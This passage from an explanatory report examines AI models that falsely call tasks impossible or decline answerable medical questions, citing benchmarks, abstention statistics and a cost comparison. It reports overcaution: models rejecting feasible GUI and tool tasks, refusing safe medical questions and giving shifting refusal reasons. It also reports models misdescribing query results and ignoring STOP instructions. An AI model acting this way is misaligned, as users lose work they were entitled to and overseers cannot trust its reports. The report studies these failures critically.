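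False refusals are more common in a narrower test of whether a single instruction, such as clicking a button, is possible on the current screen. *MEGA-GUI* (2025) used 54 infeasible instructions and 510 feasible ones. The version with the fewest false refusals wrongly rejected 3.3% of the feasible instructions (about 17) and detected 68.5% of the infeasible ones (about 37), so nearly a third of its refusals were wrong. Another version detected 78.0% of the infeasible instructions but also wrongly rejected more feasible ones.

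Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, made 1,036 tasks infeasible by removing tools that every successful agent had used. They told nine models to reply "STOP" if a required tool was missing and not to attempt workarounds. The models continued on 23.5% to 73.9% of the infeasible tasks. GPT-5.5 and gpt-oss-120b continued least often, but they also completed the fewest feasible tasks, at 51.1% and 50.1%, compared with 56.5% to 59.6% for the others. Their lower success rates could come from wrongly stopping on feasible tasks, from ordinary mistakes, or from both.

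Dividing the work between a planning model and an executing model reduced the rate of wrongly continuing to 2.6% for the best pair. However, Cheng and colleagues tested these pairs only on infeasible tasks, so a planner that always stopped would have scored perfectly. When people checked 283 of the tasks, they also found 15 that did not qualify as infeasible, mostly because another tool could do the same job. In one, the researchers had removed a dictionary but left a search engine, so an agent that called the task impossible would have received credit for a wrong answer.

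### Wrongful abstention in medicine

*Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* notes that researchers have rarely measured how often models decline medical questions that are safe to answer. It cites a test of 250 image-based questions from neurosurgery board examinations. One model declined 102 of the questions, while another attempted all 250. The questions had answers, so all 102 abstentions were unnecessary, but some may still have been honest, since a model can truthfully say that it cannot interpret an image.

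The reasons models give for declining are not always reliable. In *Do LLMs Have 'the Eye' for MRI?*, GPT-4o never gave an answer for 28% of the brain-scan images. It also refused nearly 19,000 times on images that it later assessed when the researchers asked again. Its reasons ranged from ethical objections to an inability to decide, and they changed between attempts at the same image, so these refusals are weak evidence about whether the image contained enough information.

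Irrelevant wording can also increase abstention. *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* reports how four models converted words such as "common" into numerical probabilities. The models abstained on between 31% and 94% of the prompts. Anxious wording multiplied the odds of abstention by 4.6, although regulatory guidance defines "common" the same way whether or not the person asking is worried. A severe medical condition multiplied the odds by 3.3, so the models answered less often when the person asking probably most wanted an answer.

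Most of these replies are probably cautious refusals rather than claims that the question has no answer. In the *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*, for instance, an older 8-billion-parameter Llama model declined 74% of the questions and told the user to see a medical professional. This reply is unhelpful in an exam, but it contains no false statement about the question.

*Creating Online Interactive Case-Based Learning Experiences From Educational Case Reports* describes a closer match. Trainee doctors questioned a model about patients in teaching cases, and the model declined 28 of 210 questions with replies such as "I do not have this information available". For 24 of these, the information was absent from the case. For the other four, the original case contained the test result, but the step that converted the case into a script for the model had left it out. Those four replies were wrong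 about the case, but they matched the script, and the model could not have discovered the omission from the text it had. At least 160 of the questions had answers in the original case, so the model wrongly declined at most 2.5% of the answerable questions.

### How the costs compare

A user who doubts a false claim of impossibility spends time checking it, and one who believes it may give up and never get the solution. The lost solution is easy to overlook because an abandoned problem leaves nothing to test, whereas a wrong answer may fail a test or lead to a bad result that someone investigates.

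Sutherland told Howlett that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, which can make the reputation self-fulfilling. A model's authoritative claim that a problem is impossible might discourage people in the same way, though this is an extrapolation from his remark.

False claims may also make users ignore true ones. When broken problems are rare, most impossibility claims can be false. If so, a user who dismisses them all will usually be right but will miss the problems that really are broken. None of these studies measured whether people respond this way.

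A confident wrong answer is often worse when someone will act on it without checking it independently. Yang and Wang warn that a numerical answer to an impossible engineering problem could lead the engineer to proceed with a state that cannot exist. In five of its replies in their study, Claude Opus 4.8 pointed out the flaw but still gave numbers for the impossible state. Errors in clinical data can be even harder to notice. When *M3*, a system for querying patient records, received 100 unanswerable questions, its model abstained on 69. In 12 of the others, it ran a valid query on real data but misdescribed the result.

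Wrongly calling a problem unsolvable is the worse error when a program can easily check the answer. A proof checker rejects a wrong proof with almost no effort, but a user who believes that no proof exists has nothing to submit to it. A false report is also worse than a failed attempt when an agent's actions are harmless. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, GPT-5.5 used about 1,300 tokens when it correctly stopped and 6,000 when it carried on until it failed. The 4,700 extra tokens are worth less than most completed tasks. For an agent that can delete files or send payments, a mistaken attempt could do far more harm than a mistaken refusal. In medicine, which error is worse depends largely on whether the person can quickly ask someone else.

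Suppose a mathematician asks an AI system to prove a conjecture, and it replies that the conjecture does not follow from its hypotheses. The calculation needs some assumptions:

- A proof is worth $20,000.
- Another attempt costs $213, which is the average that *ProofCouncil* recorded per problem.
- If the claim is false, another attempt has a 10% chance of success, close to the rate that Khaitan and colleagues observed.
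- Checking the claim takes an hour, costs $100 and exposes 80% of false claims.

If the claim is false, another attempt is worth 0.1 × $20,000 − $213 = $1,787 on average. The table shows the expected gain from each response, ignoring the time needed to verify a new proof.

| Response | Half of such claims are false | 8% of such claims are false |
|---|---|---|
| Believe the claim and stop | $0 | $0 |
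| Run the system again at once | $787 | −$53 |
| Check the claim, and run again only if it fails | $615 | $14 |

When half the claims are false, running the system again immediately is best, because the attempt takes little effort compared with the possible gain. When only 8% are false, doing a quick check first is slightly better, but the mathematician loses almost nothing by believing the claim. The second column corresponds to the earlier example in which half of all problems are broken, so the first column may be closer to ordinary use.

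Suppose the system had returned a wrong proof instead. An expert spends five hours looking for the flaw, which costs $500, and has a 10% chance of missing it. If a missed flaw causes a loss of L dollars, the wrong proof costs $500 + 0.1L on average. Believing a false impossibility claim costs $1,787, so the wrong proof is worse only if L exceeds about $12,900. An error in a little-read paper might cost less than that, but one in a bridge design could cost millions.

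### Checks that a user can make

The best check depends on what the model claims. If it claims that information is missing, a user can ask for the two assignments that would show this. If it claims that a conclusion does not follow, the user can ask for a countermodel. Testing what the model provides would have exposed GPT-5.2's false countermodel. But the studies described so far did not measure how often users who ask for such evidence receive something they can test. If the model fails to provide it, the claim is unsupported but could still be true.

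To check a claim that a problem's conditions conflict, a user can ask the model which ones conflict and look for each in the original problem. A made-up condition will not appear there, so this should catch the invented edges that Heyman and Zylberberg found in graph coloring. To check a claim that data are missing, the user should also confirm that the model received the whole problem. The evidence for this second check is direct but limited to the four omitted test results in the teaching cases.

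Rerunning the problem without the unneeded facts has a firmer logical basis. Adding facts can never make a determined problem underdetermined, so a correct solution to the shorter problem refutes a claim of "not enough information", but not a claim of "contradictory". To rule out a contradiction, the user must find values that satisfy the shorter problem and check that they also satisfy every deleted fact.

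Accuracy was usually higher without distractors, which suggests that this check should help, but the experiments did not test it on problems that a model had already called unsolvable. A user may also delete a needed fact by mistake, which is less likely when rewording the problem. *Same Task, Different Statement* (2026) examined reformulations of mathematics, logic and programming problems, and found that choosing the best one for each problem raised accuracy to between 80.0% and 86.4%. However, that choice was based on the results, and a user would not know beforehand which version to trust. In one example, restating the premises in symbols led a model to correctly label an argument invalid, so rewording can also lead a model to say correctly that something is impossible.

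Asking again sometimes works, as it did for many of the brain scans, although the second answer may be wrong. A second "impossible" adds little support to the first, because the model may repeat the same misreading. One solution that passes a check outweighs any number of such replies. Telling the model to assume that a solution exists, as OpenAI did, is reasonable when the user can verify the result. Otherwise, the model could give a wrong answer instead of a correct warning.
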